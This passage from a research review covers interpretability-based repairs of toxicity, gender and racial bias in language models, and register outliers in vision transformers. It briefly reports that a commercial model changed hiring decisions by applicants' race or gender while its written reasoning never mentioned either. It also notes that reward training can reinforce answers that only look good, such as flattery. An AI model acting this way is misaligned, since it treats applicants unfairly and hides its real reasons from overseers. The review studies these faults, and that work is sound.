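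The researchers trained a probe on the model's last layer to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, then looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One such neuron, in layer 19, makes several swear words more likely. This search selects neurons by their output vectors, unlike AURA, which selects them by what activates them.

The researchers first subtracted single vectors from the last layer, at strengths that gave about the same perplexity as DPO. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, subtracting the most prominent neuron's output vector lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's dense direction lowered it further, to 0.245, and training with DPO lowered it the most, to 0.208.

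Lee and colleagues compared the model before and after DPO and found that almost no weight had changed noticeably. The toxic neurons still had the same output vectors but were less active. They concluded that many tiny changes in earlier layers add up to an offset that moves the residual stream away from the inputs that trigger the toxic neurons. To check this, they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, without worsening perplexity.

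This result is strong evidence that DPO leaves the capacity for toxic text in place, but weaker evidence about how DPO suppresses that text. Turning seven neurons up tenfold could bring toxicity back even if turning them down was a minor part of what the training did.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, directly tested how much of DPO's effect comes from changes in toxicity-linked neurons, using GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each model without DPO, they took the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe and set their activations to the average values found after DPO. This technique, activation patching, isolates the effect of changing those neurons. It reproduced 23.9 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral 7B, 3.1 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. Patching only the neurons that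 promote recognisably toxic words reproduced even less of the effect.

So most of the effect comes from somewhere else, even in the model that Lee and colleagues studied. DPO makes small changes throughout the network in both accounts, but the first holds that these changes lower toxicity by keeping the activations of a few toxic neurons low, and the second that they lower it mostly through their combined effect.

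### Four groups of neurons

To see where the rest came from, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron adds to toxicity. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, neuron i contributes

mᵢ(vᵢ · w),

where mᵢ is its activation and vᵢ its output vector, as before. The activation can be negative, because the smooth functions in these models let small negative values through. In the three larger models about half of all MLP neurons are negative on average. A neuron can therefore become less toxic in four ways, which the next table shows with invented numbers.

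| Output vector points | vᵢ · w | Activation, before → after DPO | Contribution, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | 1 | 2.0 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.9 |
| Towards toxicity | 1 | −0.2 → −0.3 | −0.2 → −0.3 |
| Away from toxicity | −1 | 2.0 → 2.1 | −2.0 → −2.1 |
| Away from toxicity | −1 | −0.2 → −0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 |

Each neuron changes its contribution by only 0.1, but together they lower the total by 0.4. The toxic-neuron explanation covers only the first row. In Llama 3.1 8B, the four groups are similar in size and together contain about 239,000 neurons, roughly half of those in the MLP blocks. Most of the rest shift slightly towards toxicity. DPO's effect is what remains after these opposing shifts largely cancel out.

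Patching all four groups in Llama lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.278, compared with 0.241 for DPO. In GPT-2 medium and Mistral, the patch removed more toxicity than DPO had. This test is somewhat circular, since the researchers picked these neurons because DPO had lowered their contribution. But when they patched the neurons whose contribution DPO had raised, toxicity rose in all four models, as their account predicts.

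### Editing more than half the neurons by one per cent

Yang and colleagues then turn this finding into a fix that doesn't need DPO or preference pairs. They group neurons by the direction of the output vector and the sign of the activation, and pick a large fraction of each group, starting with the neurons most closely aligned with the probe. They then change each activation by 1 per cent in whichever direction lowers toxicity. An activation of 2.0 becomes 1.98 if the neuron's output vector points towards toxicity, and 2.02 if it points away.

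The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 measures how much the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences overlap with the real continuations, so higher is better. Perplexity is on a logarithmic scale.

| Treatment | Toxicity | Log perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 1.94 | 0.225 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.488 | 1.94 | 0.225 |
| Four groups patched | 0.278 | 1.94 | 0.207 |
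| Probe direction subtracted | 0.335 | 2.72 | 0.187 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 2.69 | 0.221 |
| 55% of neurons edited | 0.241 | 1.96 | 0.196 |
| 60% of neurons edited | 0.183 | 2.11 | 0.193 |
| 80% of neurons edited | 0.045 | 2.19 | 0.186 |

With 55 per cent of neurons edited, the method brought toxicity to the same level as DPO. It kept perplexity close to the untreated model's, while DPO raised it considerably. But F1 fell by 13 per cent, against 2 per cent for DPO, and fell further with larger edits. Yang and colleagues call this a slight decrease and conclude that their method outperforms DPO. For Llama, that conclusion depends on trusting perplexity over F1 as a measure of language quality.

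The DPO baseline may also have been weak. The training pairs seem to be the ones Lee and colleagues had made, in which GPT-2 medium wrote the preferred answers. If so, Llama was trained to prefer text from a model less than a twentieth of its size, which could explain some of the rise in its perplexity.

The edit clearly beat subtracting the probe's direction, so acting on neurons seems to have helped. Which neurons it changed within each group mattered less. When the researchers instead edited the 55 per cent with activations closest to zero, Llama's toxicity was 0.258, GPT-2's was lower than with the original selection, and the other two models did worse. The researchers could also replace the probe with the difference between the average vectors of five swear words and five friendly words. Editing 60 per cent of Llama's neurons this way gave a toxicity of 0.258 and an F1 of 0.210. The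 method mainly needs a direction that represents toxicity, to determine whether to turn each neuron up or down. These edits change more than half of the neurons, and the network's redundancy may be one reason why repairing only a few does so little.

### From shrinking neurons to steering them

Several of AURA's developers, who work at Apple, later introduced a more general method, Linear-AcT, in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024). AURA only multiplies a neuron's activation, while Linear-AcT also adds a constant, replacing activation a with ωa + β. To choose ω and β, it sorts the neuron's activations on toxic and harmless sentences into two separate lists, then finds the values that best map the toxic list onto the harmless one.

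Suppose a neuron's activations are 1, 3 and 5 on three toxic sentences and 0, 1 and 2 on three harmless ones. The best line, with ω = 0.5 and β = −0.5, maps the toxic values exactly onto the harmless ones. Subtracting 2, the difference between the averages, instead gives −1, 1 and 3, which have the right average but are too spread out. The line is meant to keep activations within the range that later layers normally receive.

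On Llama 3 8B, AURA reduced the share of continuations that the classifier judged toxic from 5.8 per cent to 1.9 per cent, and Linear-AcT reduced it to 1.35 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, was 65.3 per cent before treatment, 65.5 per cent with AURA and 64.5 per cent with Linear-AcT. Subtracting the difference between averages in every treated layer gave 1.38 per cent toxicity and 64.7 per cent on MMLU, and it also did as well as Linear-AcT's fitted lines on Gemma 2 2B. That shift is a dense direction, so fitting each neuron separately had no measurable benefit on this task.

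*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful comparison with other kinds of repair. Its method, LinEAS, trains the lines for all layers together, so that each layer's line depends on the others. The paper compares LinEAS with a prompt, "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:", and with a LoRA add-on trained by reinforcement learning. All methods that needed examples had the same 32 toxic sentences, and most also used 32 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on TET, a set of especially difficult prompts.

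| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 13.4 | 18.6 | 25.2 |
| Prompt | 21.0 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| Linear-AcT | 13.9 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| LinEAS | 12.7 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| LoRA | 7.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6.6 |

Steering worked much better than the prompt instruction, which made three of the four models more toxic on ordinary prompts. But these seem to be base models, not trained to follow instructions, so we can learn little about chatbots from this result. Training beat steering on every model and lowered MMLU scores about as little. However, it took about ten times as long, and it had an unfair advantage because the same classifier supplied its reward and scored the final results. It was also reinforcement learning rather than preference training on pairs.

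LinEAS can also select which units to steer, through an added penalty that leaves most of them unchanged. On Qwen 7B, steering about 1 per cent of units kept roughly the same reduction in toxicity, and perplexity and MMLU improved. This supports selecting units, although the experiment did not compare the selected units with a random 1 per cent.

Which method performs best in these comparisons can depend on how carefully researchers tune each one. In the LinEAS experiments, a method that adds a difference of averages to the model's activity performed poorly at its default strength. It badly damaged the models when applied to all layers and barely reduced toxicity when applied only to the middle one. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, applied it to a different part of each layer. For every method, they chose the strength that removed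 the most toxicity within a fixed limit on side effects. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the difference-of-averages method then reduced toxicity from 29.4 to 14.2 per cent, slightly better than LinEAS at 15.6.

The paper's own contribution is to steer only where needed. A probe in each layer estimates how toxic the current token's activity looks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method applies that fraction of the change, so it barely affects harmless text. With this addition, the difference of averages reached 9.8 per cent on the same model and LinEAS reached 12.8 per cent, within the same limit on side effects.

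Later papers report still larger reductions in toxicity. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports up to an 8.2-fold reduction on Gemma 2 2B, more than AURA or Linear-AcT. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) divides toxic and harmless activity into clusters and reports up to 43 per cent less toxicity than Linear-AcT. It is still unclear whether these methods would help users of current chat models. The results come from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and this line of work has not yet compared its methods with both a well-written prompt and DPO on a chat model from 2026.

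The reductions are also hard to compare, because applying a method more strongly removes more toxicity but also makes the text less fluent. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) therefore compares each clustered method with a difference of averages, whose strength is increased until both give the same toxicity. *GAPS* (2026), which controls the steering separately for each coordinate of a layer's activity, also compares methods at equal toxicity. On Gemma 3 4B, this finer control preserved much more of the model's MMLU score than steering whole tokens did, but on Qwen 3 1.7B all the methods scored about the same over most of the range.

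## Removing gender and racial bias

A single answer is often enough to show that a model is toxic, but detecting bias usually requires comparing many. A model that screens job applications can give a sensible reason for every rejection and still invite one group more often than another. To fix this, someone has to know which attribute the model should ignore, and it helps to have examples in which only that attribute varies. The case for feature-level repair is strongest when no such examples exist, but when they are plentiful, as in hiring, the most convincing repair so far used a dense direction rather than neurons or autoencoder features.

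### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, deliberately trained a classifier on biased data. Its task was to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies from a data set called Bias in Bios, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. A classifier can get every one of these examples right by using gender and ignoring profession, because the labels match gender as well as they match profession.

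The classifier was a probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right in 61.9 per cent of cases, while its answer matched the person's gender in 87.4 per cent. On its worst group, it was right 24.4 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

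Their repair method, SHIFT, has four steps.

1. They estimate how much each autoencoder feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. Instead of ablating every feature separately, they use the slope of the classifier's error with respect to the feature's activation. If a feature has activation 2 and the slope is −0.3, ablating it should raise the error by about −0.3 × (0 − 2) = 0.6. To make the estimate more accurate, they take the slope at ten points between zero and the actual activation, much as Dai and colleagues did for knowledge neurons. This gave 67 important features.
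2. A person reads those features. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activate it most and at the words whose probability changes when they ablate it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of these responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN".
3. They ablate the features judged irrelevant.
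4. If they wish, they retrain the probe on the same biased data, with those features still switched off.

They later repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, and deleted 43 of 46 features. The table gives results on the balanced set, in per cent. Answers that don't depend on gender should match it 50 per cent of the time.

| Method | Pythia: profession right | Pythia: matches gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession right | Gemma: matches gender | Gemma: worst group |
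|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Probe limited to 20 concept words | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
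| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After retraining, SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. On Gemma, ablating the gender features removed the link with gender but also damaged the classifier. Retraining on the biased data repaired that damage without bringing the bias back, because the classifier no longer had the gender features and had to rely on profession.

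Ablating random features had no effect, which suggests that the choice of features mattered. However, the random features matched the chosen ones only in number, not in activity, so this was a weak control.

The comparison with neurons is more informative. The researchers wanted to run SHIFT on neurons too but gave up because they couldn't tell what the neurons stood for. Human raters scored the most important neurons for this task at 36 out of 100 for interpretability, and the most important features at 81.5. So the researchers used the balanced labels to find the neurons that contributed most to detecting gender, which gave the neuron method an advantage. Ablating these neurons still worked much less well than ablating features, and on Gemma it made the classifier worse than before, because the same neurons also helped to recognise professions. We would expect this damage if the neurons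 were polysemantic. The test may still have put the neuron method at a disadvantage, since the researchers ablated no more neurons than features. In a grammar task in the same paper, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of Pythia's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

A simpler method did better than the neurons. It describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 words connected with the two professions, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a probe on those 20 numbers. Since this probe also learned from the biased data, the fair comparison is with SHIFT after retraining. On Pythia, SHIFT was far ahead, with 89.0 per cent accuracy in the worst group against 67.7. On Gemma, the larger model, the word list achieved most of what SHIFT's autoencoder did, with 86.7 per cent against 92.9.

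### Why the missing labels matter

Most methods for removing a misleading cue need some labelled examples in which the cue would lead to the wrong answer, such as biographies of male nurses. If there are enough of these examples, a model can be trained on them directly, and the last row of the table shows how well that works. SHIFT is useful when such examples can't be obtained.

A classifier can learn the wrong cue when the examples for each class come from different sources. If all the scans of sick patients come from one hospital and all the scans of healthy people from another, it can learn to recognise the hospital. Marks and colleagues also consider a less familiar case, in which people try to reward a model for good answers but can only reward answers that look good to them. If the training tasks are easy enough, the answers that look good are also the ones that are good, so no one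 can tell from the training data which kind the model has learned to produce. The difference could matter a great deal on harder tasks.

SHIFT replaces the missing labels with a person's judgement about features. The person has to know the task, but doesn't have to know in advance which cue the classifier is using. On Pythia's worst group, choosing features this way beat choosing them with balanced labels, by 76.0 to 62.9 per cent, but it did somewhat worse on Gemma.

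### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a much simpler repair. The method removes pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and trains an ordinary probe on what is left. The probe, on an early layer of Pythia, reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2 per cent in the worst group. These figures match SHIFT's after retraining, but the method needs no autoencoder and nobody has to read features. On the layer that SHIFT used, deleting the words gave only 86.5 per cent, so the method depends on a good choice of layer.

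The post also tests the effect of deleting only some of SHIFT's 55 features. Ten of them sat directly after the model's first step, which turns each token into a vector before any layer has processed it, so they can reflect little more than which word is present. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6 per cent accuracy and 72.3 per cent in the worst group, close to the result of deleting all 55 before retraining. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent. Most of the benefit for the worst group therefore came from deleting features that did little more than detect gendered words.

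This removes the evidence that SHIFT beats simple methods on this task, though the post attributes the result to the task rather than the method. Deleting pronouns easily repairs a classifier that recognises gender from them, but there may be no such list of words to delete for a reward signal that rewards flattery as if it were correctness. It is unknown whether SHIFT would succeed there, since its good result may have depended on the same words. SHIFT still has the advantage that a person reading features could notice a cue nobody had suspected, while deleting words requires knowing which words are the problem.

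### Finding cues that nobody suspected

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested that advantage in a much broader comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and simulated a practitioner who had five ordinary methods for training a classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activity and chose whichever did best on validation data for each task. When they added probes trained on autoencoder features to the options, the practitioner picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy fell slightly. The new probes also gave no overall benefit when examples were few, when one class was much more common or when many labels were wrong. Google DeepMind's tests of such probes also had disappointing results.

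Features looked more promising as a way to find faults in data. A single feature could tell human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. The researchers found that the ChatGPT samples tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier trained on this data could score well without learning anything about style.

They then looked for the same cue with an ordinary logistic regression probe, which they ran over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The probe's strongest responses were again to punctuation, so the autoencoder had not been necessary.

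A feature also exposed wrong labels in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The feature responded to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the original label for a quarter of them. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, but here the feature was considerably more accurate on those sentences than logistic regression trained on the original labels.

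The researchers also tried something close to an automated SHIFT. They took probes built on eight features, had a language model rank the features by relevance using written descriptions of what activates them, and dropped the least relevant ones. On two of three tasks, this improved AUROC on unusual inputs by 0.024 and 0.052, only a small part of what the probes had lost on those inputs. The main problem was that good features did not carry over to those inputs. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French. Someone who deletes features after reading English examples could miss the same cue in another language.

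In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, say that autoencoders repeatedly looked better until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. They still found the misleading cues more easily with features, partly because public websites already display what each feature responds to. They also doubt that their logistic regression trick would work if the cue were only the second or third most important thing the probe had learned. Features may therefore save time and reveal weaker cues, but nobody has yet measured either benefit against a careful search using ordinary methods.

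SHIFT also became a standard test for autoencoders. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) automated it to score more than 200 of them. A program ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much better the biased probe then recognises professions. Automation leaves out the most interesting part of SHIFT, because someone has to specify in advance that gender is the problem. The score also turned out to be a poor measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that when the program ablates 500 features, the score falls as an autoencoder's training continues. The same happened to two of four autoencoders when the program ablated only ten features. On artificial data, where the true features are known, worse autoencoders scored higher when the program ablated many features. The score therefore can't settle whether better autoencoders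 would make better repairs, and Chanin advises against using it at all.

### Steering 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Unlike a classifier of professions, a general language model needs information about gender. It should recognise that a text is about a woman without drawing unfair conclusions from that. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, report that ablating selected autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B reduced stereotypes linking race and gender to professions, while the model remained as good at recognising which group a name suggests. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output worked better for race and gender, and choosing them by how closely their activity followed the attribute worked better for stereotypes about education.

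Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the idea on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias or political views from the millions that Templeton and colleagues had found. They steered each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Many of the questions don't give enough information to answer, and on these a biased model picks the stereotypical answer instead of "unknown". They checked for side effects with MMLU and a set of questions about medical research.

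For all 29 features, steering between roughly −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU scores. Beyond that range, scores dropped sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable.

Within the safe range, the features changed the model's answers, but not always as their labels suggested. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. If we count only these two effects, the specificity measure of Barez and colleagues comes to 10/(10 + 13), or about 0.43. The mismatch was even clearer in the experiments on political questions, where a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9 per cent.

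Anthropic attributes the mismatch to how the features were labelled. An automated method labelled each feature by the kind of text that activates it, which may not match the effect of turning it up. Turning up a feature that is active in discussions of sexism might make the model more alert to sexism, or it might just bring gender into an answer where it doesn't belong. Reading features was enough for SHIFT because the researchers only wanted to remove information. Steering requires a separate experiment for each feature to find out how it changes the output.

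Two features were more useful. Turning up one labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17 per cent and the disability bias score by 7 per cent without reducing accuracy on BBQ, but the overall bias score fell by only about 3 per cent. A feature for neutrality and impartiality also lowered bias in all nine categories but may have slightly reduced accuracy. Neither feature is about any particular group, and both seem to work more like a general instruction to be even-handed, which a prompt can also provide.

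The study doesn't show whether steering worked better than a prompt. In a small experiment on abortion and immigration, prompts changed the model's answers on the intended topic, and on the other topic, about as much as the features did. The researchers did not test prompts in the same way on BBQ, and they did not compare steering with dense directions or fine-tuning. Since all 29 features had some link to bias or politics, we also don't know how much randomly chosen features would have changed the same scores. AxBench later used 500 concepts to compare feature steering with prompts, dense directions and training.

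### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied models that decide whether to interview a job applicant. They gave the models CVs that differed only in the race or gender they suggested, usually through the applicant's name, and compared how often each group got an interview. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removes almost all bias in such tests. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles, and at first found the same. The gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants was below 2 per cent in the four open models they tested.

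They then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The same instructions no longer worked. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 per cent. Three leading commercial models at the time, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 per cent with a description of Meta. The largest gap in any test was 12 per cent. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so the models were not simply following the company's stated values.

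With Meta's description in the prompt, asking the commercial models to reason before deciding eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. In 63 cases, changing the applicant's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

A better prompt might close any one of these gaps, but an employer would have to know that the gap was there. Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to make the model's activity the same for all groups. For each layer, they took the difference between the two groups' average activity, divided each coordinate by how much it normally varies, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a dense direction u for race and another for gender. They then replaced the activity v at every token with

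v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The formula applies the correction for one direction, and the full method subtracts one such term for race and one for gender.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, u = (0.6, 0.8), and a CV produces the activity (5, 5) with a White-sounding name and (2, 1) with a Black-sounding one. Their positions along u are 7 and 2. If these are also the group averages, the midpoint b is 4.5. Subtracting 2.5u from the first vector and adding 2.5u to the second turns both into (3.5, 3), so later layers receive the same input whichever name was on the CV. Ablating the direction would also make the vectors equal, but it would move both to (0.8, −0.6), far from either starting point. This may be why plain ablation left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, while moving the activity to the midpoint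 did not.

With this edit, the gaps in the four open models were typically below 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent. The researchers had found their directions in simple artificial texts, so the results on real CVs show that the edit carried over to new inputs. Some CVs revealed race only through membership of a college's alumni group, such as that of Morehouse College, most of whose students are Black. The edit also worked on these CVs, where removing names would not have helped.

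The main cost was in general knowledge, and it depended on the model, as these MMLU scores show.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The smallest model's loss of nearly four points is substantial. The edit barely changed how many applicants the models accepted overall, shifting the rate by at most 1.8 per cent in settings where the models had not been biased.

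This is the strongest result on bias, because the edit fixed a fault that prompts had failed to fix, in conditions closer to real use. The edit needed neither individual neurons nor an autoencoder, even though Karvonen had worked on SAEBench and Marks on SHIFT. Labelled examples were easy to produce by changing names, so it was of little use that autoencoder features need no labels, which is their main advantage. However, Karvonen and Marks compared the edit only with prompts. They think fine-tuning aimed at this fault might also reduce it, and pairs of CVs with different names would make good training data. Employers who use a closed commercial model can't apply the edit.

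### Pruning bias neurons

Some researchers still look for individual neurons responsible for bias. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) ranks neurons by how much their activation changes when a prompt mentions a different group. The top neuron for religion scored 32 per cent higher than the next. Setting that neuron to zero changed the bias score by only 0.12 percentage points on BBQ questions that don't give enough information to answer, and by 0.07 points on the rest. For five of nine test prompts, the model wrote exactly the same text as before.

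The paper attributes this to redundancy among neurons, which would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that DPO's effect on toxicity is spread widely. A simpler possibility is that a neuron can respond strongly to a person's religion but have little influence on the answer, as Zhang and colleagues warned about highly active units in general. The ranking also measures only the size of a neuron's response, so a high-scoring neuron may be reducing bias instead of causing it. Ablating several neurons at once (the paper ablates up to 40) could then produce effects that cancel out.

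Researchers need stronger comparisons to tell whether finding bias neurons is worthwhile, and *I CAN Debias* (2026) has a good set. It compares its chosen neurons with random neurons, those with the largest weights, those consistently active when the model gives biased answers, and those whose activity differs most between biased and unbiased answers. It also compares its method with asking the unchanged model again, with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and with training a LoRA add-on on the same BBQ examples used to tune the selected neurons. The LoRA comparison is especially useful because both methods use the same data, though the add-on has many more adjustable weights.

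*Breaking Down Bias* (2025) mainly examines how well such repairs carry over to new contexts. It compares pruning neurons with pruning whole attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Pruning neurons reduced racial bias more. When the model was tested in the same context used to find the neurons, average bias fell almost to zero. But when the researchers chose neurons using financial decisions and tested the model on commercial transactions, bias fell by only about 40 per cent. They conclude that racial bias is at least partly specific to each domain, so the company deploying a model for a particular purpose is best placed to repair it.

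In the hiring study, by contrast, directions from simple artificial texts worked on real CVs. This may be because Karvonen and Marks removed the model's representation of race, which could affect many kinds of decision, while neurons selected for their part in biased financial decisions may matter only to decisions of that kind. But a dense method doesn't guarantee that a repair will carry over. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who erased a small set of race-related directions from two smaller models. This erasure removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

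## Repairing image models

Some faults in image models come from a small number of neurons. In one case, changing a few dozen neurons fixed the fault almost as well as retraining the whole model. Toxicity and bias in language models seem to be spread over many neurons, so repairs that target only a few have had limited success.

An early success involved a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for the source of visible artefacts in the scenes it generated. They examined a layer with 512 units. For each unit, they looked at the ten images out of 1,000 that activated it most, and in about ten minutes they identified 20 units associated with artefacts. Setting those 20 to zero improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 43.16 to 27.14,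 while setting 20 random units to zero left it at 43.17. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

These figures come from images that strongly activated the 20 units, so they show how much the repair helps the worst images, not typical ones. Choosing these images also made the control easier to beat, because the random units were probably less active in them. The comparison did not include further training.

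### Patches with extreme activity

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra summary token gathers information about the whole image. Researchers often plot how strongly the summary token attends to each patch to see which parts of the image the model relies on.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that these attention maps often highlight patches of empty background. In DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels, about 2 per cent of patches have vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, and these outliers receive much of the attention. They mostly appear where a patch looks like its neighbours. A simple classifier could tell a normal patch's position from its vector 41.7 per cent of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8 per cent. Yet from a single outlier, a classifier could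 identify the type of aircraft in a picture 79.1 per cent of the time, against 17.1 per cent from a normal patch. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model replaces the local information in redundant patches with information about the whole image.

The researchers gave the model somewhere else to store that information. They added a few tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image, and trained the model from scratch with them. The outliers disappeared. The largest benefit was in object discovery, where a program called LOST uses the model's activity to locate an object without labels. With DINOv2, LOST's success rate on one set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent. This fix requires no knowledge of individual neurons, but it does require retraining the model.

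### Moving the activity to a blank token

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the neurons that create the outliers. They started with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, which matches images with text. They measured the patch vectors after every block and found that the outliers appear suddenly after the MLP block of layer 6. In that block, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on outlier patches. To find such neurons automatically, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the outlier patches of many images and selected those with the highest averages. They used ten of these "register neurons" in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2.

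The repair adds one blank token to the input, initially a vector of zeros. For each register neuron, the method moves the highest activation on any token to the blank token and sets the neuron's activation to zero on all other tokens. If a neuron's activations on four patches are 0.1, 9, 0.2 and 0, the blank token gets 9 and all four patches get 0. The extreme activity then builds up on the blank token instead of the image patches, without changing any weights.

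Ablating the register neurons lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent, while moving their activity to a blank token left accuracy at 71.3. The model evidently needs the outliers, and the only problem is where they appear. It may not need their exact content, though, because accuracy was also 71.3 per cent when the researchers ablated the neurons and gave each attention head a constant that imitated the blank token's average effect. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) supports this for models trained with registers. Their performance depends on the registers holding plausible values, not the exact values for each image, and zeros do so much harm because they are unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

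Jiang and colleagues also tried to move the outliers using the same number of random neurons in each layer. This failed even when they gave the random neurons the high activations of the register neurons, so strong activation alone isn't enough to move the outliers. Matching activation as well as number makes this test stricter than most controls in this field. Register neurons differ from the random ones in their output vectors, which have very large values in a few particular coordinates.

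The table compares the repair with a version of DINOv2 that Meta trained with registers. All figures are percentages except the depth error, where lower is better.

| Test | Unmodified | Trained with registers | Activity moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object discovery, VOC 2007 | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2012 | 36.8 | 60.2 | 57.9 |
| Object discovery, COCO | 25.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| Image classification | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
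| Labelling every pixel of a scene | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |

On object discovery, the repair achieved at least 90 per cent of the gain from retraining. The differences on the other tests are small, and some may be due to chance because the version with registers came from a separate training run.

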